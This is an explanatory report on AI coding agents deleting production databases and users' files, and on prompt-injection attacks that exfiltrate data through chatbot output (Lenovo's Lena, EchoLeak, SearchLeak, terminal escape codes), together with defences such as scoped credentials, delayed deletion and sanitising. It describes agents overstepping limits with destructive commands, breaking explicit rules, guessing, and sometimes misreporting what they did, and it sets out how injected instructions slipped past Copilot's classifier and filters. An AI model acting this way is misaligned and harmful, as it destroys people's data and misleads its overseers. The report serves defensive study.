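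Grigorev wanted to move the website of another project, AI Shipping Labs, to Amazon Web Services (AWS), where Terraform already managed the course platform. The agent advised keeping the two projects separate, but Grigorev put them in the same Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

On the evening of 26 February, Grigorev let the agent run `terraform plan` and `terraform apply` from a new computer. The state file was still on the old one, so Terraform had no record of the existing systems and began to create everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the run, but Terraform had already created some duplicates, so Grigorev told the agent to find and delete only those.

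While the agent was doing this through AWS's command-line tool, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the whole course platform. Grigorev did not notice the replacement. The agent then wrote that it would run `terraform destroy`, because Terraform had created the duplicates and removing them with Terraform would be cleaner. Grigorev thought this sounded reasonable and let it continue. Terraform removed the database, network, load balancers and servers.

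The agent used Grigorev's own permissions, which covered both projects. Grigorev could have caught the error by reading the list of what Terraform was about to destroy, but had left that review to the agent. Deletion protection for the database was off in both Terraform and AWS. AWS also deleted the automated snapshots, because the request was to delete everything.

Around midnight Grigorev contacted AWS and paid for higher-level support, which added about 10% to the bill. AWS staff found a snapshot that did not appear in Grigorev's console and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone had 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev writes, "This incident was my fault". Fortune (2026) likewise traced the deletion to a setup mistake on a new laptop.

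### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, and he calls 23 April "the day before our incident", so the date was Friday 24 April 2026. A news article archived as AI Incident Database's *Report 7311* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday. The error may come from the date of Crane's post, which appeared on 25 April according to Baba Aissa (2026) in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*.

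In Crane's account, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging when it found that some login details did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. To do so, it searched for a token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. Someone at PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete volumes. Railway's API did not ask for confirmation, and nine seconds after the agent sent a single request, the production database was gone.

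Crane says the backups were also deleted, because Railway stored them on the same volume, and that the newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars at businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data.

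Early reports treated the loss as permanent. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* described months of essential data as wiped out. Railway then recovered the database. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's public reply by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, says the customer has all its data back. The AI Incident Database says only that Railway helped to recover data. PocketOS and its customers certainly lost a working weekend.

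Abdelwahab and Crane also disagree about the backups. Abdelwahab says that deleting the volume made the customer's backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups for every customer at another site. Crane had quoted the statement in Railway's documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups".

Crane writes that every Railway token has full rights and that customers cannot limit those rights. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed and that the token in this case had the broadest scope, but concedes that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, answered Crane on the day of the deletion, "That 1000% shouldn't be possible. We have evals for this." Baba Aissa reports that much of the online reaction blamed Crane.

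### Prisma and Supabase, July 2026

The most recent of the four cases involved a personal website and a stronger model. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report based on the developer's Reddit post, describes how the developer used Claude Opus 5 to rework the site's comparison pages. The developer connected the agent directly to the live database, hosted by Supabase, and let it run commands and repair the database's structure and content by itself.

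The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which sounds like a harmless comparison. To make the comparison, Prisma can use a shadow database, a disposable copy in which it replays all past migrations to work out what the real database should look like. Madden explains that Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. Prisma normally creates and deletes this database itself, but many hosting providers don't allow that, so the user has to supply an address, and the agent supplied the address of the production database.

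Prisma emptied the live database and began rebuilding it from an outdated folder of migrations. The reset affected all 22 tables and removed nearly 130 entries about software tools, 21 comparison pages, and the site's users and reviews. Two tables were not recreated, even as empty tables, because the old migrations did not include them.

A few minutes later, the agent stopped work, checked for damage and told the developer that it had destroyed the database and was to blame. Its account was accurate, unlike the Replit agent's claim about rollback. No provider supplied a complete snapshot, but the developer recovered part of the content from backups and other copies. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) says the developer recovered or rebuilt most of it.

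### Instructions, credentials or interface

Crane puts part of the blame on the agent, which had explicit safety rules and broke them. When asked to explain itself, the agent listed the rules it had violated and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. This account is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model asked why it did something will produce a plausible explanation that may be wrong, as the Replit agent's statement about rollback was. The PocketOS agent quoted two rules. The rule against guessing plainly applied, but the other covered destructive commands in git, a program that keeps versions of code, and did not mention cloud volumes.

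The Replit incident is the one best described as disobedience, because Lemkin had plainly forbidden changes. The DataTalks.Club agent did not disobey. Grigorev had rejected its good advice, and it announced the destructive command before running it. In the Supabase case, the developer had told the agent to fix problems in the database, and no order to leave production alone was reported. The DataTalks.Club and Supabase agents both misunderstood what their commands would affect, and a rule against destroying production would not necessarily have prevented that.

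A better model may not prevent these deletions either. PocketOS used what Crane calls the most capable model in the industry, and the Supabase developer complained that weaker models had never wiped the database, though that is only one person's experience. All four incidents involved Claude models, but nobody has compared the number of such accidents with how much people use each model. *Critical Bug Report*, a forum post by a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity, describes how an agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro wiped a Supabase database while trying to reset an administrator's password.

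Overly broad credentials contributed to all four incidents. An agent building a Replit app could write to live data, and one moving a website could destroy a course platform. At PocketOS, a token for managing web domains could also delete volumes, and the Supabase developer gave the agent full access to production. If PocketOS had stored only a token limited to staging, Railway would have refused to delete the production volume.

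Providers' interfaces also matter, as an earlier case at Railway shows. On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer reported using the same API request to delete the wrong one of two volumes. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes this as the customer's own mistake and mentions no agent. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, while deletion through the dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. Railway therefore knew about this difference before the agent's deletion at PocketOS.

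Madden calls such accidents "tool failures". Prisma's older commands had warnings, but when a warning blocked an automated run, the error message included the option to override it, and an agent trying to finish a task will often use that option. When Prisma 6.15 or later detects an agent, it blocks the most destructive commands until a person consents. Prisma 8, the version that Madden's article promotes, has no reset command and plans migrations without a shadow database. This would have prevented the Supabase accident in the form it took. But Madden admits that no tool can stop a program that has the database password from opening its own connection and running any command.

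Broad credentials are the strongest of the three explanations, because narrower ones could have stopped the damage in all four cases, whether the agent disobeyed, guessed or misread a file. A single mistake was enough because there was no confirmation step or delay. The model's bad judgment started each accident, but a company using an agent has the least control over that.

### Separate environments and narrower credentials

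Separating production from staging means giving each its own database and credentials, so that credentials for one don't work on the other. PocketOS had a staging environment, but it didn't protect production because the token in the file worked on both.

Replit now separates the development and production databases more strictly. According to its documentation, the agent can change the development database but not the production one, and it reads live data from a read-only copy. When the user publishes a new version of the app, Replit applies changes in database structure to production, but first flags any that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. The user can also try the new version on a temporary copy of the live system.

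Publishing can still delete data if the user has renamed a column, because Replit drops the column's data unless the user confirms the rename when asked. Replit's restriction also covers only the production database that Replit manages, so it doesn't protect an outside database, such as one at Supabase, whose password the user has stored in the project.

Keeping systems separate takes money and effort, which is why small projects skip it. Grigorev combined two projects to save a few dollars a month, and after the accident was considering a separate AWS account for development. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev argues that limiting access matters more than trying to block every dangerous command.

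A scoped credential works only for certain systems or actions. Railway's tokens can cover a whole account, one workspace, or a single project, and a project token can be limited further to one environment. These settings limit where a token works. Crane also wants limits on what a token can do, so that one for managing domains could never delete a volume. PocketOS's live domains presumably belonged to production, so a token limited to that environment would have suited the domain work. But if it also allowed deletion, the agent could still have destroyed the database. Of the options Abdelwahab lists, only the one for outside apps, where a user grants specific permissions, clearly limits actions as well.

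Where people keep their credentials is just as important. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes another database wiped through Prisma. The company's automated deployment system could run only two safe Prisma commands in production. But the agent worked outside that system, in an ordinary session where those limits didn't apply, and got the production password from a settings file in the project folder. Without that file, the same command would have run against a local test database and done no damage.

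One solution is to keep no long-lived credentials on the developer's computer. Users of Railway's connector for AI tools log in through a browser, choose which projects it can access, and receive a short-lived token. Prisma planned a service that would back up a customer's database and then run migrations, so that the agent would never hold the database password. The agent could still request a bad migration, but it couldn't connect to the database directly.

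### Delayed deletion

With delayed deletion, also called soft deletion, a provider hides the data at once but erases it only after a waiting period. This helps whatever the reason for the deletion request, even if nobody recognises the mistake beforehand.

Railway (2025) introduced a 48-hour wait for deleted projects in March 2025, after customers kept asking for help with projects they had deleted by accident. Volumes deleted through the dashboard had the same protection, but volumes deleted through the API did not, because automated deployment scripts relied on the API to act immediately. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway (2026) extended the wait to volumes deleted through the API, and Abdelwahab says the company now also delays deleting their backups. Replit keeps a deleted production database for seven days, during which its support staff can recover it.

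The delay has to be longer than the time it takes someone to notice the deletion. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, and Grigorev was searching for backups the same evening, so 48 hours would have been more than enough for both. It would be too short for a test project that nobody opens for a week.

Delayed volume deletion would not have helped the Supabase developer, because Prisma logged in to the database and emptied it without deleting the volume. Replit's documentation also distinguishes recovering a removed database from restoring deleted rows. An agent with the database password can still drop every table, so Abdelwahab's claim that "this issue can't happen moving forward" holds only for deletions made through Railway's own interface and noticed in time.

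Deletion protection is a setting that makes a provider refuse to delete a database until someone turns it off. Grigorev turned it on in both Terraform and AWS after the accident. He acknowledges that an agent with enough rights could turn it off, but that would be an extra step whose only purpose is to allow a deletion.

### Rescue from outside the agent's reach

Kaya and colleagues, whose experiments measured damage inside the database engine, write that in each of the first three incidents, the instructions to the agent did not stop it, and a layer that the agent could not reach saved the data.

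All three incidents involved instructions, but the agents failed in different ways. Lemkin's agent broke a direct order. Grigorev's agent destroyed the wrong things while trying to follow an order. The PocketOS agent said it had guessed what its request would delete, although its instructions told it never to guess.

The DataTalks.Club and PocketOS incidents best support the claim that data was rescued from backups the agent couldn't delete. AWS restored a snapshot that Grigorev could not see, so an agent using his credentials presumably couldn't have deleted it. Abdelwahab describes Railway's disaster backups as stored offsite, and nothing suggests that the customer's token gave access to them. At Replit, the platform's earlier versions survived, although the agent had claimed to have destroyed them all. It is unclear whether the agent was unable to delete them or just didn't.

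Still, a company can't count on getting deleted data back. Grigorev had to consider that the data might be gone for good, and Crane waited more than a day without an answer. The Railway customer who deleted the wrong volume on 13 April asked the company for any snapshot or backup it had and was told only that the deletion was permanent. Railway now says it keeps disaster backups for everyone, but the public thread, which Railway's software closed automatically, records no recovery. In the Supabase case, the developer had to piece the content together from several sources. Kaya and colleagues' observation describes three fortunate outcomes and only partly fits the fourth case.

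Grigorev now keeps backups outside Terraform's control, so `terraform destroy` can't remove them with the database. Every night, an automated job creates a new database from the latest backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and runs a simple query to check that the copy works. The job then stops the copy but keeps it until the next night's copy has passed the same test. The agent no longer runs Terraform commands. It may write a plan, which Grigorev reads and carries out by hand.

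## Shell commands that delete files

AWS and Railway could recover deleted databases because each had a copy that the agent couldn't reach. Files on a developer's computer may have no second copy, and an agent with a terminal can easily delete them. The text of a command doesn't fully determine which files it will delete, because the shell rewrites the command before running it.

### What happens before a command runs

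In Bash and similar shells, a dollar sign marks a variable, which the shell replaces with the text stored in it. The shell treats an asterisk as a pattern and replaces it with the names of matching files. It replaces a tilde (`~`) at the start of a path with the user's home directory, the folder that holds their documents, settings and projects. The program receives only the result of these replacements.

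The command `ls` shows this safely, because it only lists the files in a folder:

```bash
ls "$PROJECT/"
```

If `PROJECT` contains `/home/ana/shop`, the command lists the files in Ana's shop project. If the variable is empty, only the slash remains, and the command lists the top folder of the whole file system. Bash treats an unset variable as empty, so a misspelled name has the same effect and produces no error message. A script can turn on a setting that makes Bash stop when it reaches an unset variable.

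The operating system then resolves the path by following it folder by folder to a place on the disk. A path that doesn't begin with a slash starts from the shell's current folder, so the same command can reach different files after the agent moves to another folder. A folder on the path may also be a link to another location. Linux, macOS and Windows all have symbolic links, and Windows also has junctions, which link one folder to another.

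```bash
ls mirror/data/
```

If `data` is an ordinary folder, the command lists the files in the mirror, a copy of the project. If `data` is a link to `/home/ana/shop/data`, it lists the original files, even though the command contains no reference to the shop.

When the command is a delete command instead of `ls`, these differences determine which files are deleted. The standard Linux delete command, `rm`, removes any link it finds inside a folder and leaves the linked files alone, but a custom script has to check for links itself.

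Agents have made mistakes with the tilde too. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories*, a vendor's blog post, describes a November 2025 report in which Claude Code accidentally created a folder named `~`. When the agent tried to delete the folder, it didn't put the tilde in quotation marks, so the shell replaced it with the path to the user's home directory. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, quotes Claude's reading of the log from another case, in which Claude Code deleted most of a user's Mac. The clean-up command listed three project folders and then a stray `~/`.

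### The user's rights and no recycle bin

A program runs under the account of the person who started it, and any other programs it starts normally inherit the same rights. If Ana starts an agent, the agent's shell can delete anything Ana can delete. It can empty her home directory without an administrator's password because she owns those files.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. In 207 of them, someone had confirmed harm or demonstrated an attack. Of those that showed how far the harm reached, 42% involved files outside the project, such as system files, personal documents and passwords. People rarely post about uneventful sessions, so the study cannot show how often agents misuse files.

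The recycle bin gives no protection in most of these cases. Desktop software moves a file there when someone deletes it with the mouse, but a shell's delete command normally removes the file directly. The operating system removes the file's name and marks its space as free. The contents may stay on the disk until something overwrites them, and recovery software can sometimes find them, though many solid-state drives clear freed space soon afterwards.

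### The home directory, August 2026

On 26 August 2026, the developer Sebastien Guillemot posted that Claude had deleted the home directory on a development machine. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports a loss of 700 GB, including a week's work.

In *Bad news*, Guillemot (2026) reports that agents kept filling the disk with files in `/tmp`, the folder for temporary files. Guillemot asked Anthropic's model Claude Fable to give each agent its own part of `/tmp`, which the computer would later clear. Fable pointed out that this could delete the files of an agent that was still running, and wrote a script to detect active agents. Guillemot said the script seemed too complicated. Fable then began an unrequested adversarial review, a deliberate search for flaws in its own design.

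The review twice triggered Anthropic's safety classifier, which screens for risky content. Each time, the system switched to another model, first Claude Opus 5 and then Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 found that a symbolic link inside `/tmp` could cause a clean-up to delete files elsewhere. It wrote a delete script that was supposed to work only inside `/tmp`, and tested it by running it on the home directory. The script should have rejected that path, but it deleted the directory. Guillemot adds that the script could not delete `/tmp`, so the unwanted files remained.

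The model had identified a real danger, but its test would be harmless only if the script already worked. It could have run the script on a disposable folder, or changed it to print the names of the files instead of deleting them. The Tom's Hardware headline suggests that the switch to Opus 4.8 may have contributed. That is possible, but nobody has shown that Fable would have run a safer test, and Opus 4.8 had identified the problem with links.

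The same headline blames a "variable collision", and OpenAI has described a similar mistake by its own model. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Most often, the user had given Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, full access without a sandbox. The model then tried to point `HOME`, the variable that holds the location of the home directory, to a temporary folder, and deleted the real home directory by mistake. Sottiaux does not explain the mix-up further, but the order in which Bash works makes one easy:

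```bash
HOME=/tmp/test ls "$HOME"
```

This line sets `HOME` to a test folder but lists the real home directory, because Bash replaces `$HOME` before the new value takes effect.

Guillemot's thread is the only first-hand account of the August deletion, and no outsider has confirmed the sequence of events. It opens with "It's all gone", but Guillemot later reported that many of the files were on GitHub, a website that stores copies of Git projects. Others survived as fragments in session logs, in `/tmp` and elsewhere on the disk, and Guillemot used Codex to piece them together.

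### The junctions, September 2026

A month later, another developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The developer has since deleted the post, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the project analysed historical stock-options data and that the agent had finished most of its repairs without trouble.

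The fullest account is a Russian news report, *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026). The developer had asked the agent to update a mirror of the project on a Windows computer. The existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. That script followed the mirror's 614 junctions into the live project and deleted what it found there, instead of removing the junctions themselves.

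The script's log recorded 55,550 deletions. The agent had meant to delete 7,332 of these files, which were in the old mirror, but the developer counts the other 48,218 as live files. The script was deleting more than 500 files a second, so there was little chance of stopping it in time. After the script finished, the agent told the developer to stop and read, and admitted that it had broken something. Among the reports from Zhong and colleagues that record how the agent reacted, the agent apologised in 21%, carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% and gave a false account in 11%.

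The script also damaged the `.git` folder, where Git keeps a project's history on the developer's computer. SC Media UK describes that history as unrecoverable. The developer admitted having no up-to-date copy in a remote repository on another computer. As Antipov notes, nobody has independently confirmed the size of the loss. The counts and the explanation about junctions both come from the developer's reading of a log, though the explanation fits the way junctions work.

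Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly to either report.

### Were these ordinary user errors?

Many Reddit users blamed the September developer, and *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) sums up their view as being that the developer took a foolish risk and deserved the result. SC Media UK reports criticism of the developer for having no remote backup, and advice to use version control, such as Git with a copy on GitHub, before letting an AI work on production code.

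The critics are right that the developer was responsible for keeping an up-to-date remote copy, which would have let the developer download the project's saved files again. Mistakes with variables and links are also much older than AI agents.

But neither developer wrote the delete command or asked for those files to be deleted. One had asked the agent to tidy a temporary folder and the other to update a mirror. In both cases the agent chose to write a delete script and ran it where a mistake could delete the only copy of someone's work. Sottiaux likewise mentions both the user's choice of full access and the model's "honest mistake".

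Zhong and colleagues excluded reports in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They found a fault in the model in 168 of the 290 reports and a fault in the software around it in 218. The user's approval of actions was a factor in 105, usually because the user had turned off approval prompts. These numbers overlap because one report can have several causes. The researchers counted only approvals as user causes, so the numbers don't show who was to blame for the lack of a backup.

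Version control would not have prevented either deletion, because it can only help recover files afterwards. In the August case, Guillemot had many files on GitHub but still needed disk recovery for others.

### What Git can restore

Git saves a version of a project each time the developer makes a commit. If an agent deletes files that are in the latest commit, one command brings them back. Changes made since that commit are lost unless another program has saved them.

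Git also covers only the files a developer has added to a repository. Zhong and colleagues point out that this excludes everything outside the project folder and any files the developer has told Git to ignore, which are often large or sensitive. In a data project, the ignored files may include the data. A home directory holds settings, downloads and personal documents that most people never put in Git.

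The history itself is an ordinary folder that the agent can usually delete, as happened in September. Developers can protect it by pushing their commits to a remote repository, but any commits they haven't pushed are lost with the local history. If the agent also has broad access to the remote repository, it may be able to overwrite the copy there.

Of the harmful cases whose outcome Zhong and colleagues could determine, 31% were easy to repair, for example with Git, and 29% took substantial work, such as restoring a backup. In the other 40%, some or all of the harm was permanent. These figures include leaked passwords as well as lost files.

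### Snapshots and rewinding

Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each request from the user, who can later rewind the project's files to that point. However, Anthropic warns in its documentation that rewinding undoes only changes made with the agent's editing tools, not those made by shell commands. A rewind would not have reversed the damage in either incident, because scripts did the deleting. Rewinding also skips symbolic links. For developers who build their own agents, Anthropic's *File checkpointing* lists the deletion of folders among the changes that rewinding does not undo. Anthropic tells users to keep using version control as well.

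Some file systems, such as ZFS and Btrfs, can take a snapshot of everything in a chosen area, so users can restore files whichever program changed or deleted them. A snapshot can include uncommitted work and files that Git ignores. But it covers only areas selected beforehand, and restoring a whole file system also discards any good work done since the snapshot. Users must first move files stored on other file systems to a disk that uses one of these. A snapshot on the same disk can't restore files if that disk fails.

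Zhong and colleagues built a Linux file system called YoloFS that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. When an agent deletes a file, YoloFS hides it from the agent but leaves the original in place. It takes a snapshot after each command and gives the agent a list of the changed files, so the agent can return to an earlier snapshot if the list looks wrong.

A test of YoloFS used 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, a code formatter also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed to prevent the damage in 10 of the 11 projects. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three it accepted the damage as normal, for instance when a deployment script deleted the source code after copying it. The original files were still safe, but only until the user accepted the changes.

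None of the test projects had more than 41 lines of code, so the lists of changes were short. A user would probably notice 48,000 unexpected deletions, but could easily overlook a single unwanted deletion among hundreds of legitimate changes. YoloFS runs only on Linux, so it would not have helped the developer with the Windows junctions.

### Remote backups

A remote backup can also protect files that people wouldn't normally put in Git. In early 2026 the investor Nick Davidov used Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general computer work, to organise his wife's desktop. Davidov had allowed it to delete only temporary Office files. According to Docker, it deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos, between 15,000 and 27,000 files. Apple's iCloud keeps deleted files for 30 days, and Davidov was able to start retrieving the photos, as he wrote in a post quoted in NDTV's *I Nearly Had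 A Heart Attack*.

A service that syncs folders across devices also copies deletions to all of them, so after the 30-day limit the remote copy is gone too. Zhong and colleagues found that users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the reports that covered this, but only later in 10%.

As with databases, the agent should not be able to reach the backup, so a drive that stays plugged in is a poor choice. A service that keeps old versions is safer, provided its password is not on the computer. Tom's Hardware lists a week's work among the losses from Guillemot's machine. A nightly backup of this kind would have limited that loss to a day's work at most.

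## JavaScript, HTML and links in the browser

A script in a web page can read any private email or customer records the page shows, though it normally can't empty a home directory. An AI agent's answer can add such a script to the page. It can also make the browser send data out even when no script runs.

### How an answer becomes part of a web page

Models usually write their answers in Markdown, which is plain text with marks for formatting, such as two asterisks on each side of a word to make it bold. The chat software converts the Markdown to HTML, the language that describes web pages, and the browser displays the result.

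HTML puts its instructions in tags, which are words in angle brackets. Suppose a shop owner asks how to make a notice bold and the model answers with this line:

```html
<b>Sale ends Friday</b>
```

The owner can see and copy the tags if the chat page inserts the line as text, but sees only three bold words if the page inserts it as HTML. When an answer contains a script, inserting the answer as HTML can cause the browser to run the script instead of showing it to the user.

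A single word of code can determine whether a browser treats an AI agent's answer as text or as HTML. Auth0's *Trusting AI Output?*, a blog post from a company that sells login software, recommends `textContent`, which inserts the answer as text, over `innerHTML`, which inserts it as HTML. The advice is right, but the post is wrong that `innerHTML` runs any script tag in the answer. Browsers don't run script tags inserted that way, though they do run scripts attached to other elements, such as images and buttons. A developer who tests a page only with a script tag could therefore wrongly conclude that it is safe.

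Code in an answer can also run later, when someone else views the answer. Chat software may save the answer and show it to a colleague, or a company may put it in an email. OWASP describes a marketing tool whose model-written emails could run a script in a recipient's vulnerable email program. Some chat products have a preview pane that runs a small web app as soon as the model has written it.

### What a script can reach

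A script can read the page, record what the user types and change what the user sees. When the script sends a request to the website, the browser usually attaches the user's session cookie, a piece of text the site uses to recognize a logged-in user, so the site treats the request as the user's own.

If the script can read the cookie, an attacker can copy it to another computer and use the account from there until the session ends. A site can prevent this by marking the cookie as unreadable to scripts, but a script can still act as the user while the page is open.

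Browsers limit scripts mainly through the same-origin policy. An origin is roughly one website address, and a script from one origin can't read pages from another unless the other site allows it. For example, a script on a shop's help page can't read the user's email in another tab. It also can't start programs, and it can open only files that the user has selected or given the site access to. Desktop software built with web technology, including some code editors, can lift these limits, so a script there may be able to open other files too.

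### Cross-site scripting through a model

In ordinary cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a script into text that a website shows to other people, such as a product review. With a chatbot, the script is in the model's answer. The attacker may ask for it in the chat, or plant instructions in a web page that the model will read for another user. Even without an attacker, if someone asks for example code for a pop-up message, a poorly built chat page may open the pop-up instead of showing the code.

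Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025) describes how the outlet's researchers used a single 400-character prompt to make Lena, Lenovo's customer support chatbot, include a script in its answer. Lenovo's server saved the answer in the conversation history without sanitizing it. If an attacker then asked for a human, the support agent's browser would load the history, run the script and send the agent's session cookie to the attacker.

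With that cookie, an attacker could log in as the support agent and perhaps read other customers' conversations. Cybernews adds that it "may also be possible" to run system commands and install a backdoor on company computers, but the researchers did not try this. A script in a web page can't normally do either, so the attacker would have needed a second flaw.

The researchers reported the cross-site scripting flaw on 22 July 2025, Lenovo acknowledged it on 6 August, and it was closed by 18 August, according to ITPro's *Flaw in Lenovo's customer service AI chatbot*. Lenovo confirmed the flaw and told Cybernews that it had deployed a solution "without putting our customers at risk". The statement doesn't describe the solution.

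### Images and links that carry data out

Browsers fetch images automatically, and the address of an image can contain data:

```text
https://example.com/logo.png?order=1042
```

An image's address can include data such as an order number, which the server can log when it returns the image. When a model's answer contains a Markdown image, the chat page turns the Markdown into an image element, and the browser requests the image as soon as the element appears. If an outsider's instructions got the model to put private data in the address, the outsider's server receives the data. The user may see only a broken image.

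Willison calls this "Markdown exfiltration" and has written dozens of posts about attacks that get private data out of chatbots. Willison (2025) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the three general conditions for such a leak: a system has access to private data, reads text from an attacker, and can send data out. A chat page that loads images from any address meets the third condition, even if the agent has no tool for sending messages.

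A link can carry the same data, but someone has to click it. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw that a researcher found in February 2024 in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Instructions in an email made Copilot search the user's inbox and put what it found into a link, in characters the user couldn't see. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024.

### EchoLeak, June 2025

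EchoLeak was a later flaw in the same product that required no click. Aim Labs, a security research group now part of Cato Networks, found it in January 2025. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains that an attacker only had to send an employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the email as relevant, the model followed the email's instructions. The model put sensitive data into the address of an image, which the browser then requested.

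Microsoft had three defences against this, and each had a gap. A classifier screened incoming text for instructions aimed at the model, but the email read like a request to the employee and never mentioned AI. A filter removed outside links and images from Copilot's answers, but it missed some ways of writing them in Markdown. The page also restricted the browser to loading images from a list of sites, but one of those sites hosted a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address on request, so it could relay the data to the attacker.

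The attack could expose anything in the model's context, including the chat history and any emails or files that Copilot had retrieved. Ravia says that, as far as Aim Labs knows, no setting or user behaviour could have prevented it. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and said it had fully fixed it, with no action needed from customers. The fix was in place in May 2025, before Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June.

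Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in *EchoLeak* that Microsoft's changes included removing the overlooked kinds of links and images from incoming external content. They call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its type, which is true only in the sense that it worked on a widely used product. Microsoft found no sign that anyone had used it against a customer. Willison regards it as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

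### SearchLeak, June 2026

A year later, researchers at the security company Varonis got data out of Copilot through another Microsoft service. *SearchLeak* (2026) describes the attack, which exploited a flaw in Copilot's enterprise search page and required one click. The victim opened a link to Microsoft's own website, and Copilot followed the search text in the link as instructions. It searched the victim's mailbox and put the title of an email into an image address.

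Microsoft had a safeguard that turned any HTML in a finished answer into plain text. But the page displayed the answer as the model generated it, so the browser requested the image before the safeguard ran. The request went to Bing, which the page allowed as an image source, and Bing then fetched the attacker's address to analyse the supposed image. Bing was already on the list of permitted image sources that Ravia had published the year before.

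Varonis says an attacker could have reached the victim's email, calendar and any company files the victim could open. Its warning about account takeover is less certain. The demonstration obtained an email title, which may contain a login code, but an attacker would need to use the code before it expired and might also need a password.

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) classifies the flaw as critical but scores it 6.5 out of 10. The score reflects a serious loss of confidentiality but no ability to alter data. The record, published on 4 June, lists no known exploitation. It states that Microsoft had already fixed the problem on its own servers but does not describe the fix.

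### Terminals and code editors

Many coding agents display their answers in a terminal instead of a browser. Like browsers, terminals act on some of the text they receive. They treat character sequences called ANSI escape codes as commands, for example to turn a word red. jvns.ca's *Standards for ANSI escape codes* (2025) mentions one that copies text to the system clipboard, even when the user is working on a remote machine.

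According to Invicti, the 2026 edition of OWASP's list for LLM applications expands its entry on improper output handling to include terminals and code editors that act on these codes. The entry also now includes displays that automatically fetch outside resources named in a model's output, as Copilot's page did.

Escape codes can move the cursor, clear the screen or create a fake prompt, and in some terminals they can run code, according to MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues software weaknesses. Users often decide whether to approve an agent's command by reading it in the terminal, so if an escape code hides or overwrites part of the text, they may approve something they haven't seen.

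*Terminal DiLLMa*, a security researcher's 2024 post on the blog Embrace The Red, showed that language models can produce working escape codes. The researcher built a small test program around a model and gave it a malicious file. GBHackers reports that the program's output then made the terminal flash and beep. Another test produced clickable links that could leak data, including in the terminal of the code editor Visual Studio Code.

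Escape codes can also come from a tool the agent uses. Trail of Bits' *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (2025) tested Claude Code with tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to other software. Version 0.2.76 did not filter escape codes from the tools' descriptions or results. That version dates from April 2025 or earlier, so the test is weak evidence about the current version.

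A terminal program can remove escape codes from a model's output or show them as visible characters. Its developers may want to keep colour codes, because agents use colour to mark added and deleted lines. The filter then has to distinguish harmless codes from dangerous ones, which is harder because terminals don't all interpret the codes the same way.

### Escaping and sanitising

Escaping replaces characters that have special meanings with codes for displaying them. In HTML, `<b>` becomes `&lt;b&gt;`, and the browser shows the tag without acting on it. OWASP stresses that the escaping must suit where the text will go. Text escaped for the body of a page may be dangerous inside a script or a link address, where different characters have special meanings.

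Escaping would have made Lena's answer harmless in the support agent's browser, but it also removes all formatting. If a chat page escapes everything and converts nothing, the user sees asterisks instead of bold words and gets no clickable links or pictures.

A page that needs formatting can sanitise the HTML instead, by removing all but a short list of permitted tags and attributes. The sanitiser has to interpret HTML exactly as the browser does, or a script may get past it. Copilot's filter in the EchoLeak case missed some kinds of Markdown, but all of them become the same image element in HTML, so a check after conversion would have had only one form to look for. SearchLeak shows that the check must also come before the browser displays anything. Varonis advises developers to sanitise each piece of a streamed answer as the page renders it.

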